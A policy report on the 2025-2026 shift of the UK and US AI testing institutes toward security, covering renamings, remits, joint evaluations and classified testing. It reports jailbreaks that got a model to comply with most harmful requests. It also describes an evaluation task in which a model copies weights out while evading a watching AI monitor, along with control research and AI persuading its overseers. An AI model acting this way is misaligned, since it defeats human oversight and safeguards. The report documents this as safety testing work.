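# The 2025 turn of the UK and US AI safety institutes toward security

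## What the institutes were before 2025

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test advanced AI models. They assess what a new model can do, including whether it could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, and how easily users can get past the protections its developer built in. Both bodies date from November 2023, when each was called the AI Safety Institute. The UK government renamed its institute on 14 February 2025, and the US Commerce Department remade its own as CAISI in June 2025. Because the British body kept its initials, this report calls it "UK AISI" in both periods, and uses "US AISI" for the American body until June 2025.

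The work the two institutes did, published and withheld in 2023 and 2024 is the baseline for judging whether their new names brought more classified work, narrower publication and closer ties with intelligence agencies.

### Why governments began to test models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2023 most testing of these models took place inside the companies that built them, and nobody outside could verify the results. The UK government gave this as one reason for a public testing body in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Two months earlier, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), which the institute grew out of, had written that without a neutral third party, companies would be "marking their own homework".

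Ministers also argued that "only governments can run evaluations on issues related to national security", because such tests need very sensitive knowledge. For example, judging whether a chatbot's instructions for making a nerve agent are correct requires knowing the correct method, and few people outside government do. National security was therefore part of the case for the institute when it opened.

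UK AISI was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe, and took no responsibility for a company's decision to release one.

### The UK line, April to November 2023

The UK body began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, modelled on the taskforce that had bought Covid-19 vaccines. (A foundation model is an AI system trained on huge amounts of data and usable for many tasks.) The government announced it in *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. The money was for infrastructure and public-service procurement. Ministers wanted "sovereign" national capability and wide adoption, and they treated safety mainly as a condition of public trust.

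Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, became chair in June and found only one researcher with frontier AI experience in the department. He hired people who could test models for danger. On 7 September, after its work had already changed, the body was renamed for the first time, as the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ministers told the UK Parliament that the new name acknowledged its role in evaluating systems that could threaten "public safety and global security".

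The Taskforce also named an advisory board that month. Its members included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, a deputy national security adviser, the government's chief scientific adviser for national security, and Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency.

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October 2023. On 2 November, the second day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, told a House of Lords committee that the institute would give the Taskforce a more permanent structure (*UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, 2023). Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the Taskforce's research and evaluation went to UK AISI, while finding public-sector uses for AI and building national capability stayed in the department.

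### A testing body inside a standards agency

During the same summit, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced the American counterpart in *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023). The institute was to carry out the department's share of the executive order on AI that President Biden had signed that week, by developing standards for the "safety, security, and testing" of models and for authenticating AI-generated content, and by providing test environments for researchers. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency that has worked on measurement for more than 120 years. NIST announced Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's first director in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. Within a year the department had also formed a consortium of about 280 members to support the work.

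The two institutes differed partly because of their institutional origins. UK AISI grew out of a start-up team whose chair reported to both the Prime Minister and the technology secretary, while US AISI inherited a standards laboratory's practice of issuing public guidance and consulting outsiders.

### What "safety" and "security" meant

Engineers commonly use "safety" for harm that nobody meant, such as a brake failure, and "security" for harm that an adversary tries to cause, such as sabotage. The institutes used "safety" as an umbrella word for both, and the UK institute's founding paper put both safety and security in scope.

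That paper set out four areas for early tests:

- Dual-use capabilities, meaning abilities with both good and harmful uses: help with cybercrime, biology, chemistry, persuasion, disinformation or the acquisition of weapons.
- Societal impacts, such as bias, discrimination, invasion of privacy and damage to democracy.
- System safety and security: whether safeguards hold, and whether thieves could take a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.
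- Loss of control: whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself or resist human intervention.

"Security" could mean protecting an AI system from attack, but in the phrase "national security" it referred to what hostile people or states could do with the AI. Testing whether a model could help someone grow a pathogen counted as safety work in 2023, though "security" would have fitted equally well.

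This overlap was behind an argument in February 2025, when Hogarth said that "the Institute's focus from the start has been on security". Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, replied in Fortune that the institute had also taken on social bias and the manipulation of public opinion, and had invited grant applications on both.

The early work partly supports both views. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes an experiment in which staff at the UK AI Safety Institute invented profiles of teenagers and asked a language model for career advice. When told that a teenager who liked French and History had affluent parents, the model recommended diplomacy 93% of the time, compared with 13% when the parents were less affluent. This experiment falls outside any reading of "security". However, the same document limited the misuse tests to chemical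 and biological capabilities and cyber attack. The institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) announced its first published results on named fields of testing, which were cyber, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems. Hogarth's claim fits the tests of frontier models quite well, but it does not fit the institute's remit, which was wider.

The US institute's testing plan was also narrower than its strategy. US AISI's strategy of May 2024 covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights, according to ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024). A month later, Kelly's slides for a NIST advisory committee, *U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024), described the testing plan as an "initial focus on capabilities that could pose a threat to national security".

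### One test from start to finish

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model's abilities and safeguards before its developer releases it. The best-documented one of 2024 is the joint US-UK test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the American company Anthropic released on 22 October that year.

The institutes' access to companies' models depended on the companies' consent. Nine leading companies had agreed around the Bletchley summit to let governments test their next models, as Hogarth (2024) recounted in *AI Safety Institute*, and UK AISI had begun such tests by February 2024. On 29 August, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave US AISI access to major new models before and after release. The memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign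 Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, so the companies could end that access.

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) described the procedure in a technical report. Anthropic gave both institutes access to the model for a limited period. Staff first ran trial versions of the tests on a separate set of tasks, checked the results for faults that might be lowering the model's performance, and adjusted their prompts and software. Then they ran the full set of tests and reviewed the output. Each institute ran its own tests in four domains and compared the new model with its predecessor and with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview.

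In biology, US AISI used five of the eight question sets in LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of practical laboratory questions. The model fell well short of human experts on most of them. When given software tools for analysing DNA and protein sequences, it did slightly better than the experts on sequence questions. US AISI left out biological weapons knowledge, so its published result measures general laboratory skill and is weak evidence about weapons.

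The two institutes tested cyber skills with "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a practice system and find a hidden string of characters. They counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. UK AISI rated difficulty on a scale from no skill to a "well-resourced nation state", and used tasks only up to the expert level. The new model solved five of the 14 apprentice-level tasks (36%), and the best comparison model solved four (29%). The new model solved 13 of US AISI's 40 public challenges, and the best comparison model solved 14. These counts are too small to rank the models, and the institutes warned readers against using them that way.

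The third domain was software and AI development, where the concern is that models might speed up the making of stronger models. UK AISI recorded success rates of 66% on software engineering tasks and 5% on machine learning tasks. US AISI gave the model nine machine learning problems, and it achieved about 57% as much improvement as skilled humans.

The results on safeguards were the clearest. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. UK AISI reused, without adapting it, a jailbreak it had written for the previous Claude model. The newer model complied with 77.8% of harmful requests from a public test set on the first try and 97.8% within five tries. US AISI, using only public jailbreaks, also got the newer model to answer most harmful requests.

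Both institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release. Neither could demand a change, and both said their results did not indicate whether the model was "safe or appropriate for release". Anthropic confirmed the joint test in its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*. The public report followed on 19 November, four weeks after the release, so it could inform later debate but not the decision about whether to delay the release. MLex noted in *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) that the two had never shared results from parallel tests of this kind. The institutes soon ran a second joint evaluation, which appears in a list of notices from NIST.

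### What the report held back

The report discloses methods, scores, error margins and the bugs that staff found. Nearly all the omissions are on the British side. The report has only one sentence on UK AISI's biology findings, which NIST repeated in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*: "UK AISI is not publishing its findings in this domain at this time." Of UK AISI's 47 cyber challenges, 32 were private, and it described only a handful. It called its main jailbreaks "Known Attack #1", "#2" and "#3" without naming them. It also kept private 115 requests for help with crime, which it had written in consultation with the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry.

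UK AISI had announced this practice in advance. In February 2024 it wrote that it kept details of its methods confidential because developers or others might manipulate the tests if they knew them. It aimed to publish "a select portion" of results, with limits on proprietary, sensitive or national-security information. Keeping tasks private also has a scientific use, because a model cannot have seen the answers during training. Some findings are also information hazards, meaning true information that is risky to spread, such as a working method for making a pathogen. UK AISI gave no reason for its silence on biology, and any of these reasons could explain it.

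None of them amounts to classification. Governments restrict classified information by law or rule to people with security clearance, meaning people they have vetted. US officials grade it as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to the damage they would expect from disclosure. Under the need-to-know rule, even cleared people see only what their task requires, so a cleared tester who works on cyber attacks is not entitled to read the questions on nuclear weapons.

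An institute that keeps a model test private can still show it to a visiting academic, give the scores to the developer, or publish it later. If the answer key is classified, the scores and the model's correct answers may be classified too, and staff can then discuss them only with people who have the right clearance and need the information. Outside scientists cannot rerun the test and may never learn that it took place.

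### Defence and intelligence agencies in 2024

The official US plan kept the civilian institute on unclassified work. On 24 October 2024 President Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A clause quoted by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) made the Commerce Department the main contact for AI developers for "voluntary unclassified pre-deployment safety testing". The memorandum also required US AISI to pursue early tests of at least two frontier models within 180 days, as FedScoop reported. Safety testing was therefore already part of national security policy before the institute dropped "Safety" from its name.

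Four weeks later, on 20 November, NIST announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. US AISI chaired it. The founding members included the Defense Department, with its chief AI office and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency; the Energy Department, with ten of its national laboratories; Homeland Security, with its cybersecurity agency; and the health department, through the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce's subjects included nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyber attack and "conventional military capabilities". Members were to write new tests together and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses.

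The announcement described the taskforce's membership and plans but reported no completed test. It shows that the NSA and the Defense Department had a formal place in US AISI's work seven months before the institute was renamed. The taskforce continued after the change, and by May 2026 it drew on more than ten agencies.

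## What the two renamings changed in remit

The new names are a poor guide to what changed. The British institute went on studying political persuasion, the labour market and the long-term control of AI after the government put "security" in its name. The US government chose "standards and innovation" for its centre's name but gave it mostly national security tasks. Part of the US remit had changed months before the renaming.

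### The British texts of February 2025

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's in 2024, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, a few days after an international AI summit in Paris. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, described the institute's focus as "serious AI risks with security implications", such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, and commit crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse.

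Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the change again in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons committee on science and technology. The same day he made a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025). The three texts give the same examples of misuse, but they differ on bias and loss of control.

In the press release, ministers wrote that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and that its focus would be "clearer than ever", which reads as a narrowing of its remit. The letter repeated the exclusion, saying that it matched what the public expected of such a body. The letter also said that work on bias would continue through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems, and the department's work on AI assurance, which is meant to ensure that organisations adopt AI responsibly. Meyer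 asked the government on the day of the announcement who would now monitor bias, and had received no reply by the time he published.

Kyle was softer in the written statement, telling Parliament that the team's work "doesn't centre on" freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias, and that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". By this account, the government had dropped nothing. "Always" goes too far, since the institute had published its experiment on career advice and family wealth only a year earlier, but bias was never a large part of the published tests.

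The reference to freedom of speech is harder to interpret, because the institute's founding paper did not list it as a subject. The closest subjects it listed were disinformation, persuasion and damage to democracy. Under a broad reading of the exclusion, the institute would have had to stop studying how AI changes political opinions.

The press release did not mention loss of control, and Meyer concluded that the institute no longer seemed to focus on it. Both texts of 24 February corrected that impression. Kyle cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, and wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users.

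The government also announced a new criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, at first partly on the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. Kyle also instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". (An open model is one whose weights anyone can download.) He told Parliament that US companies had led the way in taking security risks seriously, but that the government needed to examine all models whatever their country of origin. The texts also named defence and cyber security bodies as partners.

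The same press release announced an agreement between Anthropic and the government's new Sovereign AI unit on using Anthropic's Claude models in public services and scientific research. Meyer reported that officials would also use the company's data on how people use AI at work, that the deal was not exclusive, and that neither side gave financial terms. The institute was not a party to the agreement, which did not alter its remit but made the government a partner of a company whose models the institute tests. The agreement also fits the press release's argument that a security institute would raise public confidence in AI and so speed its adoption. Ministers had made a similar argument when they set up the Foundation Model Taskforce in 2023.

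Kyle made one claim that later events can test: "The work of the AI Security Institute won't change".

### American changes before the new name

In January 2025 President Trump rescinded the Biden order that US AISI had been set up to help carry out. Later that month he signed a new order calling for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". In February Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Also in February, Fortune (2025) reported on planned cuts that threatened the institute. Neither NIST nor the Commerce Department had answered the magazine's questions by the time it published.

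In March NIST changed its instructions to the outside scientists who worked with US AISI. Drawing on a report in Wired, Smith (2025) wrote in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of partners, and had told them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that by April the president's directive on ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists and their public partners.

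These press accounts of the terms show that the language of the work changed about three months before the name did, but they do not establish that any particular project stopped. The new terms also changed what NIST meant by bias. Researchers who study AI fairness usually test whether a system treats groups of people differently, for example by giving poorer teenagers less ambitious career advice. "Ideological bias" means a political slant in what the system writes. The British government told its institute not to work on bias, whereas the American government asked its partners to study ideological bias.

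### The tasks of the new US centre

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced CAISI on 3 June 2025 in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. He said that national security had long served as a pretext for "censorship and regulations", and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. US AISI had never regulated anyone and its agreements with companies were not binding, so its testing programme contained no such limits for him to lift, but he could change the centre's list of duties.

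The table compares those duties with the British texts of February.

| | UK, February 2025 | US, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New words in the name | Security | Standards, innovation |
| Misuse risks named | Chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud, child sexual abuse | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons |
| Loss of control | In the letter and the written statement | Not named |
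| Bias and fairness | Left to other parts of the department | Not named |
| Models from abroad | Test models from any country | Assess "adversary" systems, including for hidden backdoors and foreign influence |
| Economic role | A separate unit makes deals with companies | Main government contact for companies on testing; help industry write voluntary standards |
| International role | Share research with allies | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation; secure US dominance of AI standards |

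Much of the American list carried over from the Biden period. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and "lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may pose risks to national security". Biden's memorandum of October 2024 had given the Commerce Department nearly the same job, but had used the words "pre-deployment" and "safety" to describe it. CAISI was also to work on evaluations with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies, most of which already had members on the TRAINS Taskforce.

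The work on foreign models was a larger change. Lutnick asked the centre to assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and the state of international competition in AI. It would also look for backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker can trigger. Kyle's instruction to test models from anywhere simply widened a testing programme. CAISI, however, was to compare the United States with its rivals, a role that the institute's earlier plans had not given to a civilian standards agency.

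Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* described the international duties as new. According to the article, US AISI under Biden had talked to allied governments about a level playing field for companies. Lutnick asked CAISI to represent American interests against foreign regulation. This role is in tension with measurement, because other governments may give less weight to a laboratory's results if it also argues its country's commercial case.

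The list omits some earlier duties, including authenticating AI-generated content and studying risks to individual rights. Nextgov recalled that Kelly had spoken in March 2024 of watermarking, which marks synthetic content so that software can recognise it. Lutnick limited the national security evaluations to "demonstrable risks" but did not explain the word "demonstrable". It could exclude loss of control, which Kyle described only as a possibility.

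These remained the official tasks. In January 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) summarized them in a hearing charter, with the same emphasis on unclassified evaluations and on American and adversary systems.

### The AI Action Plan and NIST's consortium

On 23 July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which opens with a statement by President Trump that the country must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan's recommendations to agencies gave CAISI more to do than Lutnick had given it.

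Some of this was conventional security work. The plan recommended that CAISI work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, because the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future" (quoted in Bullock, 2025, *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*). Cybersecurity Dive reported that CAISI was also to help bring AI into the standards and equipment of incident response teams, the specialists an organisation calls in after a cyber-attack.

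The plan also made recommendations about political content. Brookings reported that NIST was to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that use AI. According to the law firm Steptoe, the plan asked CAISI to study Chinese frontier models and, "as appropriate", publish evaluations of whether they followed Communist Party talking points and censorship. The US government therefore gave CAISI the task of judging what Chinese models say about politics, whereas the British government had told its own institute to avoid judging models' political content. Steptoe also noted that CAISI cannot issue regulations, so its findings could affect companies only if another agency acted on them.

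The plan's influence is easiest to trace in the consortium that US AISI had formed with outside organisations. On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. FedScoop attributed the new name and scope to a recommendation in the plan, and saw them as a continued move away from safety. In its *AI Consortium FAQs*, published in July, NIST wrote that much of the earlier work would continue, with more attention to measurement, standards, investment, security and "economically beneficial adoption". It expected activity to "resume in earnest" in August 2026, which implies that activity had largely lapsed.

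The consortium's six planned groups show that the official vocabulary no longer matched the actual subjects of the work. One group will restart earlier work on chemical and biological security. Another, called Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations, will work with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning, to make language models reliable enough for intelligence analysis. NIST thus kept the terms "bias" and "misinformation" in a project for intelligence analysts, while the Action Plan called for removing references to misinformation from NIST's general guidance.

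Existing members had to sign amended agreements that restrict what they may say publicly about the consortium. They may use one set paragraph, which describes their collaboration on measurement for the "innovative and secure development and use of AI", and they may repost NIST's own announcements. NIST asks any member planning an opinion article to submit the draft for clearance. The rules do not address whether members may publish their own research.

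### Did the British institute's work change?

UK AISI published its first full programme under the new name on 6 May 2025, according to the trade association techUK (2025). The UK AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes the institute as the largest government team in the world working on "AI safety and security research". It lists six risk domains: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The agenda gives no details of the work on dual-use science, meaning the chemistry and biology that could help someone make a weapon.

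Cyber misuse, dual-use science and criminal misuse match the examples in Kyle's announcement. The new team focused on crime, but some of the work was older, since UK AISI already had a private set of requests for help with crime by the joint test in late 2024. According to the agenda, staff write questions that ask for technical help with an offence, such as how to embezzle from a company without alerting its auditors. They reword each question many times and put the whole set to several models. Another language model then grades every answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. The institute acknowledged that these tests covered only text and single questions, and that they measured whether a model complies, not whether its help would make a crime easier. It planned experiments comparing people who use a model with people who use only an internet search.

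The other three domains do not fit a narrow reading of "security". UK AISI began work on societal resilience, "a new research activity for 2025", in the year that, on Meyer's reading, it had stopped watching societal risks. The subjects listed include people relying too much on AI, instability in markets where many AI agents interact, and economic disruption from labour market changes, but not bias and discrimination. Those are the clearest case of a subject that UK AISI worked on before February 2025 and then gave up, as Kyle had announced.

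The agenda is a statement of intentions, so the later record matters more. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published work on reducing sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In May it announced a partnership with Microsoft that covers societal resilience research as well as tests of dangerous capabilities. In June it still listed human influence and societal resilience among its research areas.

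#### Loss of control and the Alignment Project

Work on loss of control expanded. The agenda reported a new set of 50 tasks that test whether a model could copy itself across the internet without permission. In one, the model must send out a copy of another model's weights while doing a legitimate job, without alerting a second AI system that watches for misconduct.

The agenda also gave separate sections to control and alignment. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Control research assumes that alignment may fail, and looks for monitoring and restrictions that would prevent harm even if a model worked against its operators. The control team released ControlArena, a public set of simulated company computer systems in which researchers can test such restrictions. The UK AI Security Institute's alignment team began with honesty, reasoning that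 a system that deceives its overseers could hide any other fault. In a post the day after the agenda came out, the team wrote that no known technical safeguards are reliable beyond artificial general intelligence, roughly the point at which AI matches people across most intellectual work.

On 30 July 2025 the government launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for outside researchers with the same purpose, which it announced in *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Researchers could apply for up to £1 million each, and Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million of computing. Kyle said that alignment was "at the heart of the work the Institute has been leading since day one". This is consistent with Hogarth's claim of a constant focus on security only if security includes the risk that an AI system escapes its operators'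 control, as it had in Kyle's letter.

By February 2026 the fund had grown to about £27 million and supported some 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, and Microsoft and Anthropic were also backers. Companies whose models UK AISI tests were therefore helping to pay for a research fund that it runs. Ministers promised a second round of grants that summer. By August, however, applications were closed and a similar programme was "unlikely" in 2026, though other academic grants would follow, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* page. UK AISI seems to have dropped or postponed the second round, and the page gives no reason.

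The institute did not attribute any of this growth to its new name. In the agenda, it explained that its programme had evolved with AI capabilities and with "government and international priorities". The same capabilities would probably have led to similar growth under the old name. The renaming did not prevent the expansion, which refutes the early fear that the remit no longer covered loss of control.

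#### The persuasion experiments

The best test of the exclusion of "freedom of speech" is a set of experiments on political persuasion reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). UK AISI paid for the research, and five of the eight authors list it as an affiliation. The team ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, after the renaming, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

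In the first three experiments, each participant rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on UK policy. They then exchanged text messages for about 14 minutes with a persuader, either a person or an AI model, without being told which, and rated the position again. A control group chatted with an AI model about something other than politics. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between the two groups' final ratings, in percentage points, after adjusting for participants' starting views.

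The human persuaders had strong incentives, and most had relevant skill. They included 132 ordinary online workers and 87 of the best performers from a tournament of 1,154. The team also recruited 56 competitive debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the ten topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win up to £1,000. The third experiment included 19 professional canvassers, who win support for charities and campaigns through conversation. They were paid £140 an hour.

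AI was more persuasive than every human group, leading ordinary workers by 8.2 points, the tournament's best by 5.6, the debaters by 4.6 and the canvassers by 5.9. In a second experiment, the researchers tested ways to close the gap. Forty-three debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their results improved by one point, which is within the range of chance. The researchers then limited the AI to a debater's length and speed, about 50 words in 92 seconds instead of nearly 300 words almost at once. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

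Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that the advantage comes from the volume of information. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted the size of the effect well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell when a persuader was making false claims. The analysis of claims is correlational and doesn't explain why more claims persuade better. The result with the restricted AI is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned that condition at random.

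In the fourth experiment, participants talked either to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

The effects mostly faded. When the team contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The team found no remaining effect on donations after four and a half months. Participants were paid volunteers who talked to strangers, so the results may not apply to people who can ignore a message or who already know the person writing to them.

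The authors discuss covert influence campaigns, scams, and AI systems that might persuade the people meant to oversee them, all of which could count as security problems. They also discuss election campaigns, charities and how well informed citizens are. Whatever ministers meant by freedom of speech in February 2025, UK AISI still paid for a large study of how AI changes political opinions. Kyle's claim that the work would not change holds up for this line of research.

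### What became of "safety" in the international network

In November 2024, ten members, including the UK, the United States, Japan, Singapore and the European Union, formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Their *Mission Statement* listed four areas of joint work "crucial to international AI safety". In 2025 the UK and US institutes, the network's two best-known members, dropped "safety" from their names, so the network's name no longer matched theirs.

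At a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to THE AI's *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK's AISI, Elected as Next Chair*, the American side proposed replacing "Safety" in the name with "Standards", and the British side proposed "Security". Japan, Singapore and South Korea wanted to keep the old name, and the members put off the decision until December. They also elected Oliver Ilott, UK AISI's director, as the next chair, a position that had been empty since Kelly resigned from US AISI after Trump took office.

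At their December meeting in San Diego, the members chose a name with none of the three words, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that the UK had become the network's coordinator. Ministers said the change reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. MLex reported the new name under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The timing and the earlier dispute suggest a compromise, though the members did not describe it as one.

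The network's members continued their technical work. They published a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated AI tests, which NIST also issued in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, and later met in Seoul to extend it. "Measurement" describes that work accurately, and governments with different views of AI risk can agree on it as a subject. Several members still used "safety" in the names of their own institutes. Canada has the Canadian AI Safety Institute, also abbreviated CAISI, and Australia's AI Safety Institute was among the backers of the Alignment Project by February 2026.

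## How US model testing moved toward classified channels

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick assigned CAISI to lead the government's unclassified evaluations of AI models. That wording left any classified testing to other agencies. A year later President Trump ordered a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack and gave the NSA director the deciding role. CAISI kept testing models, but it lost two directors between April and July 2026, and its results had little visible effect on the government's decisions.

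### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to test their models before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards, because testers learn little about whether a model can write attack code if it refuses to try. Evaluators from other agencies could join the tests and regularly gave feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

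The announcement also said that the agreements "support testing in classified environments", which was new. Biden's 2024 memorandum and Lutnick's 2025 list had mentioned only unclassified testing as work for the Commerce Department. A classified environment is a site or computer network that the government has approved for secret material. Testers there can compare a model's answers with secret information, such as details of weapon design or a software flaw that only an intelligence agency knows. On an open network, they have to use public or invented substitutes.

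The agreements made classified tests possible, but NIST did not say in its announcement whether any of the 40 evaluations were classified.

CAISI had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The public learned little about the terms. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed without explanation a section of its website about the three new agreements, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* in Transformer, an AI policy publication.

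TRAINS had meanwhile grown to more than ten agencies. NIST named the founding members in 2024 but has not named the newer ones, so the growth alone does not show whether the taskforce has moved closer to the intelligence agencies or added more civilian ones.

By May officials were arguing over which agency should lead. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cited a Washington Post report that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department were at odds over model evaluations. Its reporter took the planned executive order as a sign that the administration preferred the intelligence agencies. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that officials were also discussing a framework under which the Pentagon would lead safety testing of AI for federal, state and local government. Support for giving spy agencies access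 crossed party lines. Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026) reported that Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, called it "insane" for them not to have early access to models that could be used for hacking and cyber defence. He also wanted a role for the Commerce Department, the article said.

### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

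In May, Trump cancelled the signing of a first version of the order. That draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer shared it with other trusted partners, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a comparison of the two versions by the lobbying firm BGR. The signed order allows up to 30 days. It also adds the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult.

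Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026. Section 2 sets deadlines for strengthening the cyber defences of military and civilian government systems and creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. In section 4, Trump instructs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

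Under Section 3, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of Homeland Security, share the lead on model testing. They must consult the White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), the president's science adviser, and the Commerce Secretary (through the director of NIST). The text does not mention CAISI.

Under clause (a), the agencies must develop a "classified benchmarking process" to measure the advanced cyber abilities of AI models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring models. The agencies must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes this determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and, as appropriate, Defense Department officials. The Commerce Secretary is not on the list of officials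 to consult, so the Commerce Department helps design the process but is not guaranteed a say in the decisions.

Under clause (b), the agencies must design a voluntary framework that allows developers to do the following:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners";
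- work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, which may come well before public release. If a developer takes part, the government gets access to the model first, then those partners, then the public.

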